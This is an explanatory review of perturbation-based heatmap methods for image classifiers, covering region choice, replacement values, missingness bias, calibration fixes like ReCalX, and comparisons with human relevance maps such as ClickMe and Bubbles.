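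The table shows averages over several ways of choosing which regions to cover. The grid has 7 by 7 squares. SLIC is an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. "Smoothed" means each pixel's relevance is a weighted average of the relevance of the regions around it.

| Regions and relevance scores | LIME formula | Kernel SHAP formula | RISE formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
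| Grid, smoothed | 16.8% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| SLIC, smoothed | 18.2% | 18.3% | 18.8% |

Changing the formula made a difference of at most 1.2 percentage points within a row, while moving from an unsmoothed grid to smoothed SLIC segments added between 3.0 and 3.7 points. RISE seems to have succeeded more because of its soft-edged masks than because of its formula, and it might have done even better with segments that follow the image.

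The number of masked copies mattered even more. With random masks and the RISE formula, the average rose from 16.0% with 50 copies to 22.9% with 400 and 25.6% with several thousand. The formula also mattered when there were few copies. With 50 randomly masked copies, LIME and Kernel SHAP reached only 6.8%, probably because 50 results are barely enough to fit weights for 49 regions.

Smoothing the relevance scores requires no further runs of the classifier. The gradual shading inside a region is interpolated, so it does not show that the classifier responds more strongly to the centre of the region than to its edge. The improvement suggests that interpolation is often a good guess. Pihlgren and Främling caution that a heatmap that scores better on this measure may not be more useful to people.

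### Separating edges from texture

Regions also cannot separate two patterns in the same place. If a striped shirt covers a person's chest, a pixel mask keeps or hides the stripes and the shape of the chest together.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, therefore mask wavelets instead of pixels. A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular position, size and direction, and any image is a sum of wavelets b_i multiplied by numbers h_i. Large wavelets describe broad areas of light and dark, and small ones add edges and fine detail. The method, CartoonX, gives each wavelet a mask value s_i between 0 and 1 and minimises

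E[d(f(x), f(y))] + λ‖s‖₁, where y = Σ_i [s_i h_i + (1 − s_i) v_i] b_i.

Here d measures the change in the classifier's output, and v_i is random noise that replaces the hidden part of each wavelet. The penalty favours a few large wavelets over many small ones, so fine detail remains only if it helps preserve the output.

CartoonX produces a simplified grey picture rather than a heatmap. For a photograph labelled "sports car", the car stayed sharp while an SUV and some dogs became blurred. The pictures may also help explain a network's mistakes. In one photograph, a network had labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the dog looked like a baby in the simplified picture. Such explanations are uncertain, because people easily see familiar shapes in a blurred picture.

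On 100 random ImageNet images, CartoonX preserved the classifier's output better than a similar pixel-based method when both kept the same small share of their components. It took 45 seconds for one image, while the pixel-based method took 34. Kolek and colleagues also show several failures in which the simplified picture explained nothing to a person. CartoonX is based on the human-like assumption that a good explanation looks like a cartoon, with smooth areas and clear edges.

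Its successor, ShearletX, comes from Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. Shearlets are long, thin ripples that can point in many directions, so they describe edges more efficiently than wavelets. ShearletX searches for a mask m that maximises

E[f(y)] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖x̂‖₁.

The image y has noise in place of the hidden shearlet components, and x̂ is the same image without the noise. The last term removes blurry areas that the classifier does not need. In one photograph, ShearletX separated a harp from the child playing it, which suggests that the classifier could recognise the harp without the child.

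An unrestricted pixel mask can cheat by drawing new shapes. For a photograph of a barn, such a mask created the outline of a second, artificial barn. To measure this, the researchers define a hallucination score:

number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image / number of edge pixels in the image.

A score of 0.20 means the false edges amount to 20% of the edges in the original. On 500 ImageNet photographs, unrestricted pixel masks scored very high, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored almost zero. ShearletX scored slightly higher than the smooth masks but kept more of the class probability for the amount of image information it retained.

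The researchers also prove that, for an idealised image with unlimited resolution, masking shearlets cannot create a new edge. As the shearlets get smaller, their components shrink slowly at a sharp edge but quickly in smooth areas. A mask can only make components shrink faster, so it cannot turn a smooth area into an edge. The proof does not cover the noise that the classifier receives during the search. A low hallucination score shows only that the edges come from the photograph, so an explanation could score zero and still keep edges that the classifier ignores.

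### Building the regions into the classifier

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, argue that a small number of pixels is the wrong goal, because scattered pixels can reveal almost the whole picture. They trained a classifier on images in which an evenly spaced mask hid most of the pixels, and it did nearly as well as one trained on full images. Their own method, P2P, divides each image into about 100 segments. One network selects segments, and another classifies the image from those segments alone. Together they maximise

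p(y | x_m), where Σ_j m_j |R_j| / (number of pixels) ≤ τ.

Here m_j is 1 if the selector keeps segment R_j and 0 otherwise, |R_j| is the number of pixels in the segment, and τ is the largest share of the image the selector may keep. After training, P2P raises τ step by step until the classifier is confident enough, so it keeps more segments for harder images. COCO-10 and ImageNet-9 are photo datasets with ten and nine broad classes.

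| Dataset | Average share kept | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, evenly spaced pixels | Accuracy, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| COCO-10 | 40% | 89.4% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 68.7% |

On ImageNet-9, 69.3% of the pixels that P2P kept were on the object, compared with 38.5% for a random selection. On COCO-10 the figures were 47.0% and 25.5%. The choice of segmentation algorithm made little difference to these averages.

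Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tested P2P on BAM, an existing collection of pictures made by pasting objects into scenes. The label depends on the object in one version and on the scene in the other, and no other feature predicts it. P2P mostly kept pixels from the part that determined the label. When that was the object, 83.0% of the kept pixels were on it. When it was the scene, 98.2% were on the scene, compared with 77.1% for a random selection. COMET, an earlier method that masks individual pixels, did about as well on both tests, which suggests that segments are not essential for finding the right area.

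COMET, however, dims pixels instead of removing them, and the classifier could evidently still use the dimmed pixels. COMET's accuracy on ImageNet-9 was 94.1%, and it was 94.3% when the researchers inverted the mask to dim the supposedly relevant pixels instead. A dark area in a soft-edged mask may therefore look empty to a person but still contain information that a classifier can use.

P2P explains a classifier built for this purpose, so it cannot identify the features an existing classifier uses. Training the selector and classifier together also creates the risk, discussed earlier, that the choice of segments itself reveals the class.

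### How the scale of a perturbation determines the map

Even when the regions are fixed, the strength of the perturbation can change which pixels rank highest. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses methods that add random noise to an image and average the classifier's gradients over many noisy copies. It treats the classifier's output as a sum of waves. The higher a wave's frequency, the faster it makes the output rise and fall as a pixel's value changes. Frequency here does not mean fine detail in the picture.

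For a wave a · sin(2πωx), where ω is the frequency, the steepest slope is 2πωa, so a gradient exaggerates high-frequency waves. Averaging the slope over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which suppresses these waves. The combined effect is strongest at ω = 1/(2πσ), so doubling σ halves the frequency that the heatmap emphasises most.

Suppose the output depends on pixel A through a fast wave, with frequency ω = 5 and amplitude a = 0.1, and on pixel B through a slow one, with ω = 0.5 and a = 0.4. At the waves' steepest points, noise of 0.02 gives average slopes of about 2.6 for A and 1.3 for B. Noise of 0.1 gives about 0.02 for A and 1.2 for B. Increasing the noise therefore changes the more relevant pixel in the heatmap from A to B, although the classifier and the image are the same.

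Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest either choosing the noise level that best matches the classifier's own frequencies or averaging over many levels. They warn that people may be tempted to adjust the noise level until the heatmap shows what they expect. They use occlusion and RISE as low-frequency comparisons because mask size has a similar effect to noise level. Getting high-frequency maps from these methods would require exponentially more samples.

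The number of classifier runs needed also limits newer versions of RISE. In 2026, *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* introduced MHE, which favours random masks that keep the score close to its original value. The paper recommends a grid no finer than 9 by 9 when the classifier is run fewer than 4,000 times, so each cell of a 224 by 224 image is at least about 25 pixels wide. Another version starts with a 5 by 5 grid and moves on to grids of 7, 9 and 11, using each map to guide the next set of masks. This saves runs, but it may direct the search away from small features that the coarse grid missed.

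MHE also has a setting for how far a mask's score may differ from the original. Relaxing it made the heatmaps better at locating objects but worse at explaining the classifier's confidence. Tuning this setting by checking whether the heatmap lands on the object would therefore make the explanation less faithful.

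## What replaces the removed pixels

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a dog's head from a photograph means replacing it with something else, such as black, the average colour, blur or a generated lawn. The change in the classifier's score then depends on both the head and its replacement.

### How the replacement value can reverse a heatmap

Suppose a photograph shows a dark bird, with brightness 0.1, on light snow, with brightness 0.9. The bird fills an eighth of the picture, so the average brightness is 0.8. A simple classifier scores "crow" as the brightness of the snow region minus that of the bird region, which is also 0.8.

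| Replacement value | Score with bird covered | Score with snow covered | Relevance of bird | Relevance of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average colour (0.8) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When black replaces the removed pixels, the heatmap marks the snow and shows the bird as slight evidence against "crow". When the average colour replaces them, the heatmap marks the bird. The bird is already nearly black, so replacing it with black changes it very little. Similarly, the snow is already close to the average colour, so replacing it with that colour has little effect.

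The classifier in this example responds sensibly to every altered picture, so a better classifier would not solve the problem. One heatmap explains why the picture scores differently from a black picture, and the other explains why it scores differently from a uniform picture of average brightness.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) give an example from remote sensing in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. When they covered some of the farmland in an image with a black rectangle, the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. An occlusion heatmap would have marked the covered farmland as evidence against that label. The farmland still visible may explain why the score did not fall, but not why it rose. They add that a pixel value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and that near-infrared sensors always record some radiation.

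### Missingness bias

Real classifiers also respond to how strange the altered image looks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias. The classifier makes errors because of what replaces the missing content, instead of using the pixels that remain.

Researchers blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of each picture black, the predictions of a ResNet-50 shifted towards a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels make some sense for a grid of black squares, but they have nothing to do with the photographs. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

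This affects any heatmap built from such predictions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours for the hidden regions and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs. For the ResNet-50, the heatmaps agreed with one another hardly more than random heatmaps would.

In medicine, the bias can favour one diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". The classifier changed its label to "healthy" after black patches hid irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. A perturbation method would have marked those irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour.

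They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c).

Here p_c and q_c are the shares of full and masked images, respectively, that the classifier assigns to class c. If a classifier splits full scans evenly between "tumor" and "healthy" but labels 90% of masked scans "healthy", the bias is about 0.37. The bias can be zero even if the classifier handles masks badly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

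### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it cannot skip a region. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch and its position into a list of numbers called a token. It combines the tokens through attention, a calculation that works with any number of them, so an experimenter can delete a region's tokens instead of painting over the region.

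Jain and colleagues did this with a vision transformer of similar size to the ResNet-50. It often kept its original prediction when large parts of the picture were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its LIME heatmaps were also perfectly consistent, but only because there was no fill colour to vary.

A better test was to remove the regions that LIME ranked highest and see how quickly the predictions changed. The transformer's predictions changed faster when its own LIME heatmaps guided the removal than when random heatmaps or those from other networks did. For the ResNet-50, random heatmaps changed the predictions about as quickly as LIME's, presumably because black patches changed the prediction wherever they were.

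Much of the advantage comes from deleting tokens rather than from the architecture alone. The brain-scan classifier was also a vision transformer, and black patches still misled it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) argue in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* that a picture with deleted tokens remains within the model's natural input space. This claim seems too strong for a model trained only on complete photographs, though a missing patch is probably less disruptive than a black one.

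Kang and colleagues delete one of a picture's 196 tokens at a time and record how much the score falls. This avoids choosing a replacement value but, like occlusion, can miss evidence that appears in more than one patch.

Convolutional networks can also learn to classify images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 on photographs with half the patches blacked out, and its LIME heatmaps then did better than random ones. But retraining produces a different classifier, so the new heatmaps explain the retrained network rather than the original.

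### Blur, noise and averages

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and measured how often the Inception-v3 network still classified the species correctly.

| What replaced the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
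| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring a region effectively removes it only if the classifier relies on fine detail. Broad shapes and colours remain, so if the classifier uses those, the region may appear unimportant. In a test on 2,000 photographs, the correct class still had an average score of 0.32 after the whole picture was blurred.

Replacing pixels with grey assumes that a flat, average colour is neutral, but the grey patch still shows the bird's outline. Using noise assumes that a random pattern contains no evidence for any class. Noise left the fewest birds recognisable, but it also makes the picture very unnatural, so some of the fall in accuracy may be missingness bias. The table therefore cannot show which replacement value is best.

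Another option is to average over many possible replacements. Sarpong and Commey describe a method of this kind, Prediction Difference Analysis, by Zintgraf and colleagues. It gives a patch P the relevance

R(P) = f(x) − E[f(x with P redrawn) | the rest of x].

One method samples many likely contents for the patch, given its surroundings, and averages the classifier's scores. This makes the result less dependent on any one fill colour, but it requires a good model of which contents are likely. The samples can also restore what the experimenter meant to remove. For example, if the patch covers one wheel of a car, the most likely content is a wheel.

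### Generated content

An inpainter is a network trained to fill holes in photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen added one, DeepFill-v1, to sliding occlusion, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search.

One photograph scored 0.832 for "freight car". Greying out segments of the background reduced the score to 0.003, even though the car was still there. When an inpainter generated the background instead, the score was 0.898. The drop was clearly an artefact of the grey fill, since the background could hardly have accounted for nearly the whole score.

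It is harder to say which replacement was better when the patch covered part of the car. Grey reduced the score to 0.391, but with generated content it was 0.840 because the inpainter had completed the car. A heatmap made with generated content would therefore give that part almost no relevance. This is correct in the sense that the rest of the car was enough to infer what was missing, but the classifier may still have been using the part that the inpainter restored.

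Across 1,000 photographs, a grey patch outside the object's bounding box changed the score by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a generated patch. Much of the relevance that ordinary occlusion gives to the background may therefore come from the grey patch itself. With LIME, the classifier's top class for about a fifth of the greyed-out copies was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). This almost disappeared when generated content replaced the grey.

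The heatmaps themselves improved less. The error in locating objects fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for sliding occlusion, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME and from 24.4% to 24.0% for the mask search. Simplifying the mask search, with blur in both versions, had reduced its error much more, from 29.4% to 24.4%.

Generated content also depends on what a second model has learned, whereas the experimenter knows what a grey patch adds to the picture. DeepFill-v1 learned from the same collection of photographs as the classifier, so the two may share associations. If horses often appear above hurdles in the collection, an inpainter might fill a hole above a hurdle with part of a horse. The classifier's score would then stay high, and the removed horse would seem irrelevant.

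This problem grows with the size of the removed area. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used the inpainter to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a newer image generator, Stable Diffusion, to edit a picture towards the classifier's second-ranked class. When the generator filled more than half the picture, it often added another object, so the paper replaces at most 50%. The generator also cannot draw some of ImageNet's more finely distinguished classes.

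Generated content therefore seems best suited to testing whether a small region is necessary. To test whether 5% of the pixels are sufficient, a generator would have to fill in the other 95%, and the classifier's decision might depend mostly on the generated content. A plain replacement value is easier to interpret in that test, despite its artefacts. For small regions, it makes sense to try both, because if a region ranks highly with grey and with generated scenery, its rank is unlikely to be due entirely to either replacement.

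### Recalibrating the classifier on masked pictures

*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes ReCalX, a method that corrects the classifier's scores and leaves the altered pictures as they are. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Masking disturbs this match, and a perturbation method then counts these errors in confidence as relevance.

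ReCalX works as follows:

1. Take a set of photographs with known labels. The researchers used 200.
2. Divide the possible amounts of masking into ten ranges, from 0–10% of the pixels to 90–100%.
3. For each range, make several randomly masked copies of every photograph, ten in the tests.
4. Find the number T, called the temperature, that makes the scores on these copies fit the true labels best.
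5. When making a heatmap, use the temperature for the share of pixels hidden in each altered picture.

If z_k is the classifier's raw output for class k, the corrected score is

f_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The classifier becomes less confident at temperatures above 1 and more confident at temperatures below 1. With two classes and raw outputs of 4 and 2, the top class gets a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. The order of the classes never changes, so if black patches make the classifier mistake a horse for a maze, ReCalX can reduce its confidence in "maze" but cannot make "horse" the top class.

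*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, tests four ImageNet models. The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of masking; an error of 0 means perfect calibration. SigLIP is a model that matches pictures to text.

| Model | Zeros, before | Zeros, after | Blur, before | Blur, after |
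|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Calibrating on unmasked photographs alone was much less reliable than ReCalX. When zeros replaced the removed pixels, it increased the vision transformer's largest error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX also made the heatmaps more stable under small changes to the input.

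Decker and colleagues prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort a single heatmap. Let φ be the heatmap, φ* the one a perfectly calibrated classifier would give, d the number of features and CE the largest calibration error. With probability 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ − φ*‖₂² ≤ 2 CE + √(8 log(1/δ)).

For a probability of 95%, the last term alone is about 4.9. The left side cannot exceed 4, because Shapley values for a score between 0 and 1 lie between −1 and 1. The limit therefore gives no guarantee for any single Shapley heatmap, and the case for ReCalX depends on experiments.

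The 2025 paper that introduced ReCalX used 200 ImageNet photographs to compare heatmaps with the regions people considered important for recognising the object. It reports the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A separate test measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the object.

| Model and method | Correlation with people, before | After | Relevance in box, before | After |
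|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Shapley | 0.164 | 0.240 | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Vision transformer, Shapley | 0.126 | 0.172 | 33.5% | 34.9% |
| SigLIP, Shapley | 0.196 | 0.221 | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| DenseNet, LIME | 0.193 | 0.210 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Vision transformer, LIME | 0.157 | 0.168 | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| SigLIP, LIME | 0.204 | 0.211 | 41.3% | 41.7% |

Every figure improved, although the classifiers' decisions and the replacement value stayed the same. This suggests that unreliable scores on masked pictures caused some of the original mismatch with people, though probably a small part, since the highest correlation after the correction is only 0.24.

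The box results are weaker than they look, because some of the heatmaps may be little better at locating objects than relevance spread evenly over the picture. In Agarwal and Nguyen's sample of ImageNet photographs, a box around the whole picture counted as correct about 60% of the time, so in those pictures the object's box must have filled at least half the area. Evenly spread relevance would therefore put at least 30% of the total inside the boxes on average, and probably more.

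Sridhar and colleagues use a more flexible correction, MCal, which replaces the raw outputs z with Wz + b. They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that masked copies get the class the classifier chose for the full picture. Unlike ReCalX, MCal can change the predicted class. On medical data, it often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did.

But MCal assumes that a masked picture should keep its original class, even if the mask hides the tumour. The correction could make the classifier seem less dependent on the tumour than it is. MCal also has about a million parameters for a thousand classes, so it can easily fit quirks of the pictures used to set it up.

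### Five replacement values for one flood detector

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested how much the replacement value matters for a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. The network labels each pixel as water or background, which differs slightly from classifying a whole image. They covered one patch at a time and measured how the water score changed across the rest of the area predicted as water.

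- **The darkest value in the image** marked mostly background as relevant. Water reflects little radar back to the satellite and looks dark, so covering dry land with this value made the land look like water.
- **The average background value** gave results that varied with the scene. In some scenes water counted as evidence for water, and in others as evidence against it.
- **A random value based on the surroundings** and **a patch from another image** gave similar results to the background average, probably because most of the dataset is background.
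- **Shuffling the pixels within the patch** highlighted shorelines, where shuffling mixes water with land.

The researchers then erased regions in order of relevance. With the darkest-value heatmaps, the network's water map stayed fairly accurate until they began erasing the water, so the background that these heatmaps ranked first was not what the network needed most. Heatmaps that ranked water first did better. In one group of scenes, erasing the top 30% of regions reduced accuracy to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. No replacement value produced the most faithful heatmaps in every kind of scene.

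The differences between groups of scenes call for some caution because the researchers formed the groups partly from the relevance scores. The differences between heatmaps of the same image with different replacement values are more informative. The erasing test also needed a replacement value. Noise did not work because the network classified it as water, so Schlegel and Hänsch replaced water with average background and background with average water.

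### Choosing between heatmaps of breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examines this second use of replacement values, in tests that compare heatmap methods. The researchers made heatmaps from the gradients and attention of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They altered the scans only to test the heatmaps. The table shows the deletion test results, where lower scores are better.

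| Heatmap | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first when black replaced the removed pixels, and Grad-CAM ranked first when white or the scan's minimum value replaced them. The two methods tied when the researchers blocked the patches from the attention calculation. The confidence intervals overlap, so these differences are too small to mean much.

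When black replaced the removed pixels, HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random heatmaps, and the best method scored only 0.009 better than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM was clearly better than random. The black value was far outside the normal range of the scans, so it probably disrupted the classifier wherever it appeared.

The study covers 116 test scans and one classifier, which was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But the deletion scores for RISE, LIME and sliding occlusion on ImageNet also came from a test with a single replacement value, and those methods might have ranked differently with another value.

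## How explanations compare with human judgments

To check whether a heatmap agrees with people, a researcher first needs a map of what people consider relevant. Researchers can make this map in several ways, and the results can differ for the same photograph.

### Outlines and marked regions

The simplest human map is an outline or a box around the object, and most of the localisation scores in earlier sections use one. An outline shows where the object is, but not which parts people need to recognise it. Someone who recognises a zebra by its stripes may pay no attention to its hooves, but the outline counts both equally. Everything outside the outline counts as irrelevant, although the surroundings can help people recognise what a picture shows.

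In the online game ClickMe, people mark the informative parts of an image. ClickMe grew out of an earlier two-player game, Clicktionary, which Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph and moves the mouse over it. The other player starts with a black screen and tries to name the object as fast as possible while patches of the photograph, 18 by 18 pixels each, appear around the teacher's pointer. The patches appear at random intervals, so the teacher cannot plan exactly what to reveal.

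In ClickMe, a neural network takes the place of the second player, which made it possible to collect about 500,000 maps for ImageNet photographs. The maps show how often players uncovered each pixel, but not the order in which they uncovered the regions. Since the players were helping a network rather than a person, some may have learned to reveal what worked for the network.

### Perturbing the picture for people

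In two older techniques from psychology, researchers alter pictures and record how people's answers change. These techniques are perturbation methods applied to a person instead of a classifier.

Bubbles, which Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001, is the sparse version. It shows a picture through a few randomly placed round windows with soft edges and covers the rest with grey. The visibility of pixel u is

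V(u) = 1 − Π_k (1 − b_k(u)),

where b_k(u) is 1 at the centre of window k and falls towards 0 further away. Overlapping windows make a pixel more visible, but V never exceeds 1. After many trials, the researcher adds up the masks, giving more weight to those that allowed people to answer correctly. RISE does nearly the same calculation with a classifier's score in place of people's answers.

Reverse correlation is the dense version. It adds random noise to every pixel and asks, for example, whether the picture shows a face. The researcher then computes

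C(u) = (average noise at u when the answer was "yes") − (average noise at u when it was "no").

Psychologists call the result a classification image. A positive value at a pixel means that brightening it made "yes" more likely. If a person decided by adding up the pixel values with fixed weights, C would on average be proportional to those weights, just as the smallest l2 change is for a linear classifier.

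Estimating C can take many trials. Suppose this person gives weights of equal size to all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 black-and-white picture and says "yes" half the time. Each pixel then has so little influence that its value in C takes about 300,000 trials to reach twice the random error. If only 500 pixels matter, about 3,000 trials are enough. Bubbles needs fewer trials because it tests whole regions, but this requires the same assumption as RISE, that relevance varies smoothly over areas about the size of a window.

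### What people mark and what they need

Outlines and ClickMe maps record stated relevance, the features people say or show are important. Bubbles and reverse correlation measure behavioural relevance, the features people's answers depend on. The two can differ because people do not always know which features help them recognise an image.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe an example from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Participants ranked 50 segments of each scene photograph by relevance, putting the object that defined the scene first. A second group, who saw the segments one after another, recognised the scene from fewer segments when the order came from an explanation of a network than when it came from the first group. The explanation had included more of the surroundings, which the second group needed but the first group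 had ranked low.

Müller and colleagues compared two kinds of human map from an earlier study in which 25 people classified 60 photographs. One kind came from tracking people's eyes during the task, when they had been told to look deliberately at the relevant parts. The other came from shapes they drew around the area they considered most relevant. The researchers kept the top 5% of each photograph according to each kind of map and painted the rest black. They did the same with heatmaps of a ResNet-152 network made by two non-perturbation methods. Grad-CAM uses activity in the network's last convolutional layer, and XRAI adds up gradients within segments of the image.

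Another 24 people saw a class name followed by one of these regions and judged whether the two matched. Mismatched names came from a similar class, such as "lighthouse" for a windmill. The researchers also ran the ResNet-152 on the same regions. The last column shows how often the correct class was among its top five predictions, out of 365 classes.

| Region shown | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | People's errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects |
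|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

It hardly mattered whether people selected a region by gaze or by drawing. The quality of the explanations depended on the type of image. Grad-CAM often kept the base of a lighthouse and hid the top, while in indoor scenes XRAI chose things like table legs and dark computer screens, which are hard to identify on their own.

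The network did better with the regions people had drawn than with those from its own explanations, so it could use the parts people marked even though its heatmaps ranked other parts higher. For lighthouses and windmills, then, some of the mismatch between the heatmaps and the regions people drew seems to come from the explanation methods.

There were only 20 photographs of objects, though, and every altered picture was 95% black. Blacking out so much of a picture can greatly affect the results, since the network did poorly with gaze regions even though they overlapped considerably with the drawn ones. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the scattered, blob-like shape of the gaze regions. For indoor scenes, the correct class was never among the network's top five predictions, whichever region was left visible.

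### Occlusion maps beside ClickMe maps

Dawoud and colleagues did include a perturbation method. They compared ClickMe maps with three kinds of explanation on 102 ImageNet photographs from 17 classes:

- **Occlusion**, with a black square of 32 by 32 pixels, explained a ResNet-50.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** traced the same network's score backwards through its layers.
- **ProtoPNet** is a different classifier, built on a ResNet-50, that compares parts of the image with typical parts it has learned. The researchers used the area that best matched one of these parts.

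Participants started with an almost black picture. Every four seconds more pixels appeared, beginning with those the map ranked highest, and participants had one minute to name the object. The study's 76 registered users completed 3,836 rounds.

| Map used | Object recognised | Average pixels shown | Photographs on which this map needed the fewest pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 81% | 3,007 | 43 |
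| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 29 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 16 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 14 |

ProtoPNet leads partly because it could reveal more of the picture than the other methods, up to a sixth. Occlusion had the lowest recognition rate, but it needed the fewest pixels on more photographs than either LRP or ProtoPNet did. It seems to work well when the occluding square matches the size of an informative part and badly otherwise. It did particularly poorly on rockets.

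Explanations that helped people recognise objects were often unlike the maps people had made. Dawoud and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each explanation and the ClickMe map. It was usually slightly positive for LRP. For occlusion, it was close to zero or slightly negative on many photographs, yet people still recognised three quarters of the objects. Similarly, Decker and colleagues found rank correlations no higher than 0.24 between people's maps and LIME or Shapley heatmaps.

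The likely reason is that a photograph can contain several regions that are each enough for a person or a classifier to recognize the object. ClickMe players may reveal a horse's head when the legs would have been enough. A low correlation with a ClickMe map is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap highlights regions people cannot use.

A high recognition rate is also weak evidence that the heatmap is faithful. If a classifier relied on a copyright tag to recognize horses, the correct heatmap would reveal the tag first, and people would fail to name the horse. Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge that showing only the top 10–15% of features may hide signs of such shortcuts.

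### Testing explanations by what people do

*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately people recognise photographs, instead of asking them what is relevant. Participants saw a photograph from one of ten categories for a tenth of a second, then a grey screen for equally long. They then chose which of two objects the photograph had shown, such as a dog or a bird. Averaging the accuracy for each photograph over the nine possible wrong alternatives shows which photographs people find easy and which they find hard.

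If masked photographs still contain the pixels people normally use, those that were easy or hard before masking should remain so. Muzellec and colleagues therefore measure consistency, the correlation across photographs between people's accuracy on the masked versions and on the originals.

The researchers first compared two kinds of human map on 40 photographs. One kept only the object, outlined by hand, on a grey background. The other came from Bubbles, with 50 masks per photograph, 20 windows per mask and about 36,000 trials in all. They combined the masks into one map per photograph, then showed new versions of the photographs that kept only the map's highest-ranked pixels.

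| Version shown | Accuracy | Consistency with originals |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Bubbles | 0.83 | 0.56 |

People recognised more of the cut-out objects, but their performance on the Bubbles versions better predicted which original photographs they found difficult. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the presence of the object does not fully explain how people recognise it.

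The paper gives pixel percentages of 90.88% for the object-only versions and 80% for the Bubbles versions. These are probably the shares of pixels hidden rather than shown, because the Bubbles versions showed between 5% and 50% of the pixels and the paper describes the object-only versions as having very few. If so, people saw about 9% of the pixels in the object-only versions and 20% in the Bubbles versions, and the extra pixels may account for some of the higher consistency.

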